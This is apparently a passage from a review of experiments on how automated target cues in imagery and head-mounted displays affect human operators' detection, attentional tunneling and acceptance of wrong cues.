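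In three blocks of 12 images, red rectangles marked some of the objects. The researchers told the analysts that 80%, 50% or 33% of the marks in a block were correct. Each block had an unmarked counterpart with mirror images of the same scenes. Each cell in the table below gives the result without marks, then the result with marks. Setter and colleagues did not report the response criterion, c, so the last column is calculated from their average hit and false alarm rates.

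| Share of marks that are correct | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.576 → 0.710 | 0.177 → 0.273 | 1.58 → 1.79 | +0.37 → +0.03 |
| 50% | 0.691 → 0.686 | 0.236 → 0.233 | 1.49 → 1.43 | +0.11 → +0.12 |
| 33% | 0.659 → 0.524 | 0.258 → 0.208 | 1.08 → 1.33 | +0.12 → +0.38 |

Hit rates changed by +0.134, −0.005 and −0.135 at the three levels of reliability, and each level differed significantly from the other two. False alarms moved in the same direction by smaller amounts, but this effect was borderline significant. The change in d' did not depend significantly on reliability. Setter and colleagues concluded that the marks had changed the analysts' criterion and not their sensitivity. The criterion shifted in the direction it should for marked objects, according to the formal models.

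The size of the shift is less certain because the unaided results also differ between blocks. Without marks, analysts found 58% of the targets in the block paired with the 80% reliable marks, compared with 69% and 66% in the other two. Perhaps the images in that block were harder, or analysts were still influenced by the block they had just finished. With marks, they found 71% of targets at 80% reliability and 69% at 50%, so most of the 13-point gain at 80% comes from the low baseline. Across the three marked blocks alone, analysts still became more cautious as the marks became less reliable, with c rising from +0.03 to +0.12 and then +0.38.

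The sensitivity figures also have problems. Setter and colleagues give the change in d' for the 80% marks as −0.208, but their columns show a rise of 0.208, and the signs in the other two rows are also reversed. For the 33% marks, the columns show d' rising from 1.08 to 1.33, but d' calculated from the average hit and false alarm rates falls from 1.06 to 0.87. This is not necessarily an error, because averaging each person's d' can give a different answer from calculating d' from average rates, but it makes the result for that block hard to interpret. With only 12 analysts, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same.

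The main limitation for uncued targets is that Setter and colleagues combined the hits on marked and unmarked targets. If the system marks 8 of 10 targets, and analysts recognise 80% of the marked targets and 35% of the unmarked ones, their total hit rate will be 71%, the same as in the block with 80% marks. Compared with the unaided rate of 58%, they would have done much better on marked targets and much worse on unmarked ones. But the total would also be 71% if they had improved equally on both.

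The fall in hits with the 33% marks is surprising, because analysts could have kept their unaided hit rate by ignoring the marks. One explanation is that analysts took a mark as evidence that an object was not a target. If half the objects in an image are targets, an object whose mark has a 33% chance of being correct is less likely than average to be a target. In the same image, 50% marks would give no information, which would explain why they had almost no effect. Setter and colleagues do not say what share of the objects were targets, so this is a guess. Another possibility is attentional tunneling, in which analysts searched less carefully outside the rectangles. Analysts would have missed mainly marked targets under the first explanation and mainly unmarked ones under the second.

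Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts valid figures for a system's reliability. They also expect performance to improve if the system shows its confidence in each mark, because analysts could then relax their criterion only for the marks most likely to be correct.

### Pilots reviewing infrared frames

*Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994) provides more direct evidence about unmarked targets. Twelve US Army AH-64 Apache pilots searched simulated infrared imagery for stationary vehicles and compiled a list of targets. In the manual condition, they steered the sensor themselves. In the aided conditions, the sensor scanned the area automatically while the helicopter hovered in view of the targets, and the pilot did most of the reviewing after the helicopter had dropped behind cover.

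The software first showed up to 18 detections as small cut-outs from the images, six at a time. Pilots could then step through the 92 frames of the scan to check any remaining detections and look for targets the software had missed. This procedure cut the helicopter's exposure time from 258 seconds to between 37 and 61 seconds, and pilots missed no more targets than when they searched manually.

The pilots missed only 42 of 3,095 targets across the experiment. The simulated software detected an average of 60% or 90% of targets, depending on its threshold. If the targets were split about evenly among the four aided settings and the manual condition, the software left roughly 600 unmarked. Even if all 42 misses were among those, the pilots would have found more than 90% of the unmarked targets. But conditions were favourable, because the vehicles stood out clearly from their surroundings in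 the infrared images and the pilots could take as long as they needed.

More than half of the targets that pilots missed when using an aid had never appeared on their screens. After checking the aid's detections, pilots looked for other targets only in a small area around the main group of vehicles. In sample scans, they viewed from 48 to just over 100 square degrees with an aid, and from 150 to more than 400 in manual searches. The assigned area was 270 square degrees. De Maio and Becker attributed the limited search to the interface, which made stepping through frames slow and laborious. Pilots missed these targets because they stopped searching too soon, which the formal models leave out.

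The number of false alarms mainly affected how long the task took. One aid used only the infrared sensor and, at its looser threshold, averaged about 20 false detections per scan. The other combined infrared with radar and averaged fewer than five at the same detection rate. Pilots missed about as many targets with either aid, but they finished their lists more than 50 seconds sooner with the combined one. Searching with the infrared aid took as long as searching manually. The limits of one to four false alarms from earlier studies may therefore not apply when operators have time to check every mark.

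Loosening the threshold reduced the share of missed targets that never reached the screen, but lengthened the task. Pilots rejected false detections faster than they labeled real targets, so the average time per detection fell even though the total time rose. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the looser threshold was quicker.

Most of the non-targets that pilots listed were wrecked vehicles, which looked like targets. Marking an object that did not resemble a vehicle, such as a rock or a cow, did not make pilots more likely to report it. This suggests that pilots shifted their criterion for marked objects rather than simply deferring to the software on some of them.

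### What still images leave out

All of these experiments predate deep-learning detectors, which may make different mistakes. A network trained to recognise vehicles may produce fewer false alarms than the detector in the launcher experiment, but more of them may look like vehicles. The experiments above suggest that people find such false alarms the hardest to reject.

*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the US policy organisation SCSP, describes computer vision as mature and criticises American intelligence and defence agencies for still relying mainly on people to analyse imagery. But a detector's own accuracy does not show how much it will help an analyst.

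*The Effects of AI Highlighting Methods and Display Color Coding* describes a more recent experiment on AI cueing, in which 120 people search simulated maritime scenes in colour or monochrome. It compares text alerts and boxes with a method that blurs the surroundings. Blurring could make uncued targets easier to miss than a box would, because it removes detail wherever the software has found nothing. Participants also search without AI support before and after using it, so the experimenters can measure whether people do worse once it is removed.

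Still images suit measurements of accuracy and response criterion because the experimenter can count every object and every answer. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, explains that the usual signal detection methods fit a pilot's task less well because they typically present one possible target at a time, while a pilot sees moving terrain that may contain several targets and has limited time to decide. The F-16 targeting pod that Turner discusses has a field of view only 1.67 degrees wide, which aircrews compare to looking through a soda straw.

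Moving video has no obvious number of non-targets from which to calculate a false alarm rate, so engineers plot the share of targets a system detects against the number of false alarms. Turner had twelve people watch infrared video from low-level flights without cues, and scored them both in this way and with a form of d'. The two sets of scores had a strong linear relationship, so researchers can measure people's accuracy in moving scenes and compare it with a detector's.

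Workload and search over time are harder to study with still images. The observers in the launcher experiment never had to decide that there was nothing to find. Neither See and colleagues nor Setter and colleagues gave participants another task while they searched. De Maio and Becker's pilots sat in a simulated cockpit, but the flight was prerecorded, so they did not have to divide their attention between the sensor display and the terrain outside.

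## Immersive search experiments and the missed uncued target

Someone searching a real landscape has to decide where to turn and when to stop, often while doing something else. In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of Illinois began testing cues under these conditions. They projected terrain around each participant and occasionally added an important target that the cueing system never marked. With cues, people found the ordinary targets faster but missed the unmarked one more often. The researchers attributed this to attentional tunneling, though other explanations are possible.

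### A rare target near a common one

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, asked 16 people to act as Army scouts. Eight were civilian students or staff at the university, and eight were military personnel, mostly from its officer training programme. Each participant sat in the middle of a room about 10 feet across, with hilly terrain projected on three walls. Participants wore head-tracking glasses instead of a real HMD. A computer added the symbols an HMD would show, within a 60-by-60-degree region that moved with the head. Participants could still see the terrain outside this region.

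In each block of 20 trials, participants searched for six tanks, six soldiers and six land mines, one at a time and without knowing which kind to expect. In the remaining two trials, a nuclear device appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. Yeh and colleagues told participants that reporting the device took precedence over reporting anything else. They also gave it more contrast with the terrain than the other targets had, so that participants would not miss it simply because it was hard to see.

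Every tank and half of the mines had a cue, but the soldiers and the nuclear device never did. The cues never pointed to the wrong thing. Each one started as an arrow showing which way to turn and became a reticle when the target came into view.

Participants pressed a button when they found a target. They pressed a second button to identify a tank or soldier as friend or foe, or to report a nuclear device. They then said the target's compass bearing aloud, the walls went dark, and the next trial began. While searching, they also had to watch a bar at the lower left of the display and press a button within five seconds of the bar passing a marker. This task represented jamming an enemy who was tracking them by radio.

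Participants found about 98% of the expected targets. They reported the nuclear device in 72% of the trials where it appeared near an uncued soldier, but in only 53% of those where it appeared near a cued tank. The 19-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002), and the test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 30 points.

The benefit of the cues is clearest for the mines, because only some of them were cued. Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, but they found nearly all the mines either way. If every scene contained a cued target and one in ten also contained a nuclear device, a 19-point drop in detection would mean about two more missed devices per 100 scenes. A commander would have to decide whether the time saved over those 100 scenes justified missing those additional devices.

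### Where the cue appeared

Half of the participants used a world-referenced display, whose symbols corresponded to positions in the landscape. The arrow moved around the edge of a 40-degree circle as the head turned, so that it always pointed at the target, and the reticle then appeared over the target itself. The other half used a screen-referenced display, whose arrow stayed in one place, low in the field of view, and tilted to show the target's direction. When the target came into view, the reticle replaced the arrow in the same place, so participants knew that the target was somewhere in front of them, but not exactly where.

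The two kinds of cue shortened the search for mines by similar amounts, so most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing which way to turn, and little from the reticle on the target.

Participants tended to find the nuclear device more often with the world-referenced display, although a reticle directly over a target might be expected to hold attention there more strongly. Yeh and colleagues put the advantage at 17% and suggest that symbols tied to the landscape help people attend to the display and the scene together. They note that Wickens and Long (1995) found something similar with head-up displays, which show symbols on a fixed transparent screen in front of a pilot. When the symbols lined up with the outside scene, pilots no longer had extra difficulty noticing unexpected events.

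Yeh and colleagues conclude that world-referenced displays partly counteract tunneling, but their evidence is weak. The display had no significant effect across all target types. For the nuclear device, the advantage was borderline significant near uncued soldiers and not significant near cued tanks. If the world-referenced display had reduced the tunneling caused by the cue, it should have narrowed the gap between tank trials and soldier trials, but these results do not show that it did. Only eight people used each display, so differences between the two groups could also have produced the advantage.

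World-referenced symbols also had disadvantages. Participants were less accurate at telling friend from foe, and military participants took about 0.6 seconds longer to do so. The reticle cannot be the main cause, because the same pattern appeared with soldier targets, which had no reticle. Participants were also slower to report bearings. The compass scale lay along the true horizon, so anyone looking down had to raise their head to read it.

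### A cued target can end the search

Participants could report only one object per trial. Reporting the cued tank ended the trial, so the device counted as missed even if the participant would have noticed it a second later.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a searcher has a constant chance per second of noticing each object, and reports whichever one they notice first. The probability that they report the device is then

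P = D / (D + T)

where D is the rate at which they notice the device and T is the rate at which they notice the other target. A probability of 72% near a soldier means that D is 2.6 times the rate for soldiers. For the probability to fall to 53% near a tank, the rate for tanks must be 2.3 times the rate for soldiers. If cues made tanks that much quicker to find, this would explain the whole drop, even if people were just as good at noticing the device as before.

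The model also fits the response times. When participants reported the device, they reported it sooner if it was near a cued tank than if it was near a soldier. This would happen if a quickly found tank left time for only the fastest detections of the device. The cue could also have sped up these reports by turning participants towards the part of the terrain that contained the device, which is Yeh and colleagues' explanation.

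It is less clear whether cues sped up the search enough to explain the drop. Detection times in the experiment ranged from about 5 to 15 seconds, but the longest were for mines. Times for tanks and soldiers differed by less, so early reports of tanks may explain only part of the drop.

Participants were supposed to give the device priority, so ideally they would have looked for it before reporting a tank. But if the two devices in each block were divided evenly between tanks and soldiers, only one tank in seven had a device nearby, and looking further would have wasted time in the other six cases.

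De Maio and Becker's helicopter pilots also stopped searching too soon, but many of the targets they missed had never appeared on their screens. By contrast, the nuclear device was so close to the tank that anyone facing the tank had both in view. This makes tunneling a more plausible explanation for missing the device, but it does not rule out that participants reported too soon. Head-tracking data showed that targets sometimes passed through the middle of a participant's view unnoticed, so people may need more than a brief look to find even a visible target.

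Attention that is too narrow and a search that is too short can both leave the operator's unit with a missed target, but a designer needs to know which one caused the miss. An operator who stops too soon might find more targets if the software let them report several objects or showed which areas they had not yet searched. Neither change would necessarily help an operator who looks straight at an uncued target without noticing it.

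### Expectation, clutter and the choice of targets

People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, even without cues. This probably helps explain why participants missed the nuclear device so much more often than the other targets, despite its higher contrast. But the device was unexpected whether it appeared near a tank or a soldier, so its rarity alone cannot explain the difference between those two cases.

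When participants saw an arrow, they knew that a tank or mine lay in that direction. Without one, they had to search all three walls for a soldier or a mine, which gave them more opportunities to come across the device. The 72% detection rate near soldiers therefore reflects a wider search as well as the absence of a cue.

Without an arrow, participants largely followed habit. They often turned right from the centre wall before looking left, and sometimes missed a target straight ahead of them. Yeh and colleagues found that with cues, a mine's position no longer affected how long people took to find it. Following a cue instead of a habit helps searchers find the cued target, but it may take them away from uncued targets that their usual scan would have crossed. The experimenters reduced this risk by placing the device where participants were likely to pass it on the way to the other target,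 but in the field an uncued target could be anywhere.

The comparison also mixes the effect of cues with any difference between tanks and soldiers, because all the tanks had cues and none of the soldiers did. Yeh and colleagues gave tanks and soldiers similar contrast with the terrain, but their shapes still differed. If tanks are easier to find than soldiers, they would have ended more trials early even without cues. Mines would have allowed a fairer comparison, because half had cues, but the nuclear device never appeared near a mine.

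The arrow and reticle also cluttered the view, which may have distracted people and made them miss the device. An experimenter can separate the effects of clutter and tunneling by adding symbols that look like cues but give no useful information. If these symbols cause as many misses as real cues do, the information in the cues probably isn't the cause.

### Cues that are sometimes wrong

In the nuclear device experiment, participants had no reason to doubt the cues. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, compared cues that were 100% reliable with cues that were 75% reliable. Sixteen military personnel searched for camouflaged targets in terrain seen from a simulated drone, while also doing a task that involved recognising terrain features. Half controlled the route, and the other half watched a route someone else had flown.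 The researchers also varied how realistic the images were.

Participants again found expected targets more easily with cues but were less likely to notice unexpected ones. Less reliable cues helped them less in finding expected targets, but participants then noticed more of the unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object.

Tunneling would explain this if doubt about the cues made people spread their attention more widely. But less reliable cues should also make people search longer, because they still have to search the rest of the scene after rejecting a wrong cue. They might notice an uncued target in that extra time without spreading their attention any more widely.

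The rates from the nuclear device experiment can show how large a change this alone might produce. Suppose that a quarter of cues are wrong, and that after a wrong cue people search as they would without one, finding 72% of unexpected targets. After correct cues they still find 53%. Their overall rate would then be

0.75 × 53% + 0.25 × 72% ≈ 58%

The improvement is only about 5 points. A much larger one would suggest that people had also changed how they searched when the cues were correct, which would be stronger evidence that their attention was less narrow. To check this, researchers would have to report detection separately for trials with correct and wrong cues.

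The result suggests that tunneling could get worse as detectors improve, if operators respond to better cues by searching less of the scene themselves. Making cues less reliable just to reduce tunneling would not be sensible, because operators would lose some of the benefit of correct cues and would sometimes act on wrong ones.

Participants depended more on fully reliable cues when the images were more realistic, although Yeh and Wickens found that realism did not directly affect trust. In her dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), Yeh attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see. Participants may then have been right to depend more on the cues, because a cue deserves more weight when targets are harder to see.

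Controlling the route did not directly affect trust either. Yeh attributes its effects to the extra mental effort it required, which influenced how people performed with unreliable cues. Operators may know that a cue could be wrong but have too little attention left to check it.

### Attention to the display itself

A display can also distract people without cueing any targets. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) asked 18 Dutch military pilots to keep a simulated fighter aircraft level in cloud. The pilots used a projected horizon line to correct the aircraft's roll. In most runs, they also had to keep a moving cross inside a circle that turned with their heads. The circle was either 30 or 1.5 degrees across.

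The pilots sometimes moved the stick the wrong way and made the roll worse, an average of 2.8 times without head aiming, 3.9 with the large circle and 4.9 with the small one. The large circle was so easy to use that they kept the cross inside it almost all the time, but they still flew less accurately than without head aiming. Adding about 54 distracting symbols had no significant effect on either task.

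Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that aiming caused attentional tunneling, but ordinary competition between two tasks could produce the same result. With the small circle, the pilots also aimed less accurately when the aircraft was harder to control. If aiming had captured their attention, their aim should have held up better while their flying got worse. The researchers had also told the pilots to treat the two tasks as equally important, so somewhat worse performance on both is unsurprising.

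No software recommended targets in this experiment, so the errors cannot be a response to automation. Comparing people who use an HMD with cues to people who use no display would therefore not isolate the effect of the cues. Yeh and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the compass scale and the monitoring task in every trial and adding cues only in some. Participants did the monitoring task equally well with and without cues, although the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

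HMDs can also cause misses by restricting what people see. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment by Hettinger, Nelson and Haas (1994) in which pairs of people tried to find each other's simulated aircraft. One person in each pair wore an opaque HMD with a 60-degree field of view, and the other sat in a dome with a wider view. People in the dome found the other aircraft faster and more accurately. In the nuclear device experiment, participants could see past the edges of the simulated display, so a restricted view cannot explain why they missed the device. An operator with a real HMD might face both problems.

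### Later tests with uncued threats

Records of where people look can help distinguish these causes, because someone who never faced an uncued target missed it for a different reason than someone who looked straight at it. White and Davis (2010) studied both scanning and detection in *Effects of cue reliability on target detection and visual scanning*, published by the US Army Research Laboratory.

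Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something visible because attention is elsewhere. Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, tracked participants' eyes while they played a video game in which they watched over a scene and clicked on every threat they saw. Some of the frequent threats had cues, but a rare type never did. Because participants could click on more than one threat, reporting a cued threat did not prevent them from reporting a rare one.

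Nicoll varied how often the rare threat appeared and whether the cues gave useful information:

| | Rare threat | Cue conditions | Effect on detection of the rare threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game, same people with and without cues | Appeared repeatedly | Informative or none | No clear loss, but a trend towards more misses with cues |
| Video game, separate groups | Appeared once | Informative, uninformative or none | More misses with either kind of cue |
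| Virtual reality, separate groups | Appeared once | Informative, uninformative or none | Informative cues gave results similar to the earlier experiments; uninformative cues gave results closer to those with no cue |

Experiments in which the rare threat appears only once are closer to a real surprise. Participants who have already seen a rare threat know to look out for another, which may be why there was no clear loss when the threat appeared repeatedly. But in the Illinois experiment, participants found a nuclear device less often near cued tanks, even though each had at least 20 trials with the device and knew that it took priority.

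Uninformative cues also increased misses in the video game, so clutter can cause some of the harm that researchers might otherwise attribute to tunneling. But Nicoll found different patterns of attention with the two kinds of cue. In the experiments with separate groups, he also measured the brain's responses to visual stimulation, which can show attention to something a person is not looking at directly. He concludes that useful cues draw attention away from uncued targets, while useless ones add clutter that causes misses only in some settings. Uninformative cues did little harm in virtual reality, which supports this distinction.

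*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments in which people searched for a routine target and a less expected, more important one that never had a cue. The experiments used a wide desktop display, a head-mounted display that overlaid symbols on the scene, and a moving scene in virtual reality. Cues made the search for routine targets more efficient in all three, but there was only a trend towards missing more of the important uncued targets. The evidence that people followed incorrect cues was stronger.

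Some of the cues showed both the general direction of a target and its exact location. These double cues helped most with the HMD, where a target could easily lie outside the display's field of view. Warden also discusses the idea that people can spread their attention widely or concentrate it on a small area, depending on how precisely a cue indicates a position. If so, an outline around a target should impair detection of other targets more than an arrow that shows only a general direction. The nuclear device experiment gives this idea little support because participants did not miss more devices when the reticle marked the tank's exact position.

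Small experiments may miss a real effect, especially if each person encounters only one rare target. In the Illinois experiment, cues raised the miss rate from 28% to 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 100 people in each group. If cues raised the miss rate only to 38%, each group would need about 350. Showing each person several rare targets gives more data per participant but makes the targets less surprising.

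The existing results make it likely that cues can increase misses of uncued targets, but the size of the effect is uncertain and depends on the task. The 19-point difference near cued tanks probably overstates how much cues narrow attention, because some participants may have reported the tank before they had time to notice the device. But it could understate how many uncued targets operators would miss in the field, where a target may be hard to see, far from any cue and of a kind nobody has told them to expect.

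## Experiments in which the cue points to the wrong object

Cues can also do harm by marking something that is not a target. An operator who accepts a false cue may report or attack the wrong object, and will also miss the real target if there is one. In most of the experiments below, participants accepted many wrong cues even though researchers had warned them that cues could be wrong. Accepting some wrong cues does not by itself prove automation bias.

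### How a false cue gets past the operator

A cue saves time by letting the operator inspect one object instead of many, so the operator can catch a wrong cue only during that one inspection. Operators who go straight to the cued vehicle may also be less prepared to judge it, because they have not already examined and dismissed other vehicles and so learned how closely a non-target in that scene can resemble the target.

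An operator who mistakes the cued object for the target may have skipped the inspection or only glanced at the object. They may also have looked properly and still made the mistake because the object closely resembles the target, their memory of the target has faded, or the cue has lowered the amount of evidence they require. The error looks the same in either case, so researchers need other measures to tell which happened.

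Response time can help show whether people checked the cued object. People who skip the check should accept wrong cues as quickly as correct ones, while people who check should hesitate when the object does not quite match the target. The comparison must include only accepted cues, because people who reject a cue usually go on searching, which raises the average time for all wrong cues. Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at the features that distinguish the object from the target, although people can look at a feature without noticing it.

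An experimenter can also vary how closely the wrong object resembles the target. Someone who never checks will accept a fuel truck as readily as a near copy of the target, while the wrong objects accepted by someone who checks will mostly be near copies. The experimenter can also compare the share of correct cues that people accept with the share of wrong cues they accept. If the shares are equal, inspecting the object did not help people tell correct cues from wrong ones.

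### Pilots who followed the map

In *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, Conejo (1998) tested 18 pilots from instrument flying classes at the University of Illinois. Before each simulated approach, pilots read a description of a target, such as a particular hill, and had ten seconds to study a map. They then flew towards the target for about three minutes, comparing the view ahead with a moving electronic map. They said "fire" when they were sure they had found the target, or "abort" when they were sure it was not there.

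On some approaches, the electronic map highlighted an object in bright red. The highlighted object was the right target only 40% of the time. Otherwise it was a similar object nearby, and in most of those cases the real target was missing from the scene. Conejo warned pilots that highlights could be wrong, but did not tell them how often, and never told them whether their answers were correct.

Pilots chose correctly about 80% of the time without highlights. Correct highlights raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and did not save time. Wrong highlights significantly reduced accuracy, but pilots remained about as confident and often responded just as quickly as they did to correct highlights. If the target was missing, they tended to choose another object, usually with high confidence, instead of aborting.

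Pilots made these errors quickly and confidently, which suggests that they did little checking. But they had seen the first map for only ten seconds, so they may also have remembered too little to check the highlights against. Conejo suggests that they may have doubted their own memory more than they trusted the highlights. On some approaches the map also showed a flashing landmark near the target. The landmark was always correct and could have helped pilots notice a wrong highlight, but it generally did not reduce the errors. Conejo suggests that these reliable landmarks may have made highlights in general seem more trustworthy than they were.

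It is hard to say how much of the drop in accuracy the wrong highlights caused. Each of the 20 approaches had either correct highlights or wrong ones, and this did not vary between pilots, so the approaches with wrong highlights may have been harder to begin with. The same may be true of the missile launcher experiment. The target was also always present on approaches without highlights. Some pilots might have chosen a similar hill when the real one was missing, even without a highlight on it.

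### Arrows, maps and pictures

Conejo's highlights appeared on a map, so pilots had to find the marked object in the outside scene. An HMD can place the cue over the scene. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared HMD cues with cues on a handheld display. Participants looked for targets hidden in terrain while also doing a monitoring task. The HMD helped them find cued targets, even when the cue gave only an approximate position, because they did not have to keep looking down. It did not help with uncued targets, and when it also showed irrelevant information, the clutter made targets harder to find than with the handheld display.

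Warden and colleagues describe a comparison by the same research group in which soldiers used cues that were 85% reliable. An arrow on the HMD helped more than the handheld display when the cue was correct, but did more harm when it pointed to a non-target. Warden and colleagues suggest that a cue is more compelling when it seems to be part of the scene. The handheld display may also have prompted soldiers to check, because they had to work out which object in the scene it referred to.

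Warden and colleagues had 56 psychology students search a room for one of 48 small objects built from coloured toy blocks. Participants studied a picture of the object for five seconds before each search. They searched without help or with one of three cues on a head-mounted display: an arrow that pointed to the object, a map of the room that showed its position, or a picture of the object that stayed on the display. Half of the participants had cues that were always correct. The researchers told the other half that the cues might not be perfectly reliable, and two of the 12 cues of each type were wrong for this group.

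Participants found objects about 10 seconds faster with the arrow than without a cue. They were two to three seconds slower with the map than with the arrow, and about 15 seconds slower with the picture, so the picture was slower than no cue. All three cues improved accuracy, which was about 65% without a cue. In the group that received some wrong cues, participants were correct 89% of the time when the arrow was correct and 80% of the time when the picture was correct.

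On the trials with wrong cues, the object that participants had studied was not in the room at all, and the arrow or map led them to a similar one. The right response was to select a practice block that meant "object not present". Participants did this much less often with the arrow or map than with the picture:

| Cue | Correct response to a wrong cue | Average time when correct | Average time when incorrect |
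|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 13% | 41 s | 11 s |
| Map | about 13% | 38 s | 15 s |
| Picture | 43% | 52 s | 38 s |

The figure for the map is a calculation from the average of 23% across the three cues. (One sentence in the paper gives 57% for the picture, but this is the share of incorrect responses.)

Warden and colleagues conclude that participants followed the arrow and the map blindly on most of these trials. The responses suggest that checking accomplished little. If every incorrect response to a wrong arrow was an acceptance of the object it pointed to, participants accepted 89% of correct arrows and 87% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.67 for the picture. These values are rough because participants could also have chosen another object.

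But "blindly" may be too strong. Eleven seconds is much longer than it takes to turn towards an object and press a button, so participants may have compared the object with their memory of the target and failed to notice the difference. The wrong objects differed from the targets in only two respects, such as the colour and shape of a block. With the picture, participants took an average of 38 seconds to give an incorrect response. They had clearly searched, so many of these errors must have come from participants who looked and were still persuaded that the wrong object was the target.

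The arrow and the picture also differed in more than how compelling they were. On trials with wrong cues, the arrow directed participants to the wrong object, while the picture still accurately showed the object they had studied, even though it was not there. The picture also spared them from relying on memory. A fairer test of the arrow would also keep the picture of the target on the display, so that people using either cue could check equally well.

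Rejecting a wrong cue also took a long time. Participants who rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, probably because they then searched the rest of the room for an object that was not there. This average comes from only about seven responses, since each of the 28 participants saw two wrong arrows and few rejected them. Still, the researchers had asked participants to be fast as well as accurate, which gave them a reason not to check whether the cue was wrong.

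### Errors made by a real detector

In that experiment, the researchers chose which cues would be wrong and made sure that the wrong objects resembled the targets. Raikwar's *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (2024) instead tested errors made by a working detector. The same experiment appears in Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues' *Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (2024). In a "Wizard of Oz" study, people secretly control a system that seems automatic.

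The researchers trained a neural network on synthetic images of 40 toy block objects and connected it to a camera on the participant's headset. An arrow pointed to whatever the network identified as the target. Twenty-five people used this system, which was correct 88.9% of the time on average, and another 28 used an arrow that was always correct. Everyone searched for the same 40 objects with and without the arrow. The researchers told both groups that the system could fail and that they should confirm its suggestions.

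The perfect arrow raised accuracy from 88% to 99% and cut search time from 9.2 seconds to 3.7. With the detector's arrow, accuracy was 91%, not significantly better than the 90% that the same people achieved without it, and search time fell only from 9.7 seconds to 8.3. With an error rate of 11%, the detector lost almost all of the benefit. Doubt about the cues may explain some of the lost time, but the detector was also at a disadvantage because it could recognise an object only once the camera was pointing towards it, while the perfect system had every object's position from the start.

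Participants followed the detector in 88 (79%) of the 112 cases in which it was wrong. Their accuracy averaged 33% with wrong cues and 88% with correct ones. These figures do not quite agree, perhaps because some are averages over people and others over trials. Searches took 16.3 seconds with a wrong cue and 7.3 seconds with a correct one.

Raikwar takes the longer searches as evidence that participants often noticed a problem, searched for the real target, failed to find it and accepted the cue anyway. This would be a third way of accepting a false cue, in which the person settles for the cued object as the best remaining candidate. But the search times do not show how common this was, because they include searches in which participants rejected the cue. Separate averages for accepted and rejected cues, like those in the table above, would help in estimating it.

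Raikwar also concludes that automation bias was stronger with a real detector than in the experiment by Warden and colleagues. The figures suggest the opposite: when the cue was wrong, participants were correct on 33% of trials with the detector, compared with 13% with the arrow in the earlier experiment. The two experiments are also not closely comparable. Participants using the detector could study the target for as long as they liked and found the objects much easier to recognise, judging by their unaided accuracy of about 90%. The real target was also still in the room, and the detector's arrow could correct itself if the participant turned towards that target.

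A real detector makes the kind of errors operators would actually meet, but the experimenter cannot control how closely the wrong object resembles the target. Detectors and people may also mistake different objects for the target. If a detector points to something no person would mistake for the target, even a brief check should catch the error.

*Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025) extends the research to wider outdoor scenes. One cue showed participants which way to turn their head, and another marked the target's location. Participants did better with both cues than with one, especially when the target was outside their immediate view. Performance still declined when the cues were wrong. Two cues from the same detector do not independently confirm each other, because a single detector error makes both wrong.

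### A tracker that confused its targets

Operators can also fail to correct a mistake that develops after they have handed a task to the software. In *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* by McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998), eight participants followed up to eight targets on a simulated display centred on their own ship. Every 40 seconds, they received a new list of signals and had to decide which target each signal came from, or whether it was noise. They could do this themselves or assign any target to an automatic tracker.

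The tracker looked for a signal near each target's last known position. If two targets passed close to each other, it could swap their signals and keep following each target under the wrong label. The display would still look orderly apart from an odd bend in the two tracks, whereas in Conejo's experiment a wrong highlight could conflict with a description that pilots had just read.

McFadden and colleagues varied how widely the tracker searched for a matching signal. With the widest search, it could keep tracking 85% of its targets, but only 78% without mixing them up. In this condition, participants finished their work in less than half of each 40-second period, so they usually had time to look for mistakes. Yet among the four participants who used the tracker most, uncorrected tracker errors rose from 1.8% of targets with the least reliable version to 4.3% with the most reliable. In the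 scenario with the clearest cases of two targets passing close to each other, they rose from 1.3% to 10.9%.

Participants also had a graph of recent performance, but it showed the tracker's score only when they opened the tracker's own list of signals. The graph gave an overall score and did not identify which target was wrong, so participants who saw the score drop would still have had to examine the tracks.

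Errors could have risen as the tracker improved even if people monitored it just as carefully. A more reliable tracker kept hold of more targets, so it had more opportunities to confuse them, and an undetected swap counted as another error at every update. The difference in these errors between heavy and light users was not statistically significant, with only four people in each group. But participants left visible errors in place even though they had time to spare, so a shortage of time cannot be the whole explanation.

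Relying on the tracker still helped overall. With the most reliable version, participants and the tracker together followed 92% of targets, compared with 66% when the tracker was useless. Heavy users also made fewer matching errors of their own, so the total hardly changed. When the tracker lost a target, it returned the signal to the participant's list, which made the failure obvious and easy to repair. The swaps were more dangerous because nothing prompted participants to look for them.

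### When following a wrong cue is a mistake in judgement

According to the formal models, accepting nearly all cues may be the best policy if most are correct and the wrong ones are hard to recognise. By this argument, the experiments with wrong cues emphasise the losses from a policy that people adopted because it usually helps.

The results from Warden and colleagues give this objection some support. In the group shown some wrong arrows, five-sixths of the arrows were correct, so a participant who accepted every arrow would have scored 83%. Combining the actual scores for correct and wrong arrows gives an overall accuracy of about 76%, so participants would have done better by accepting every arrow.

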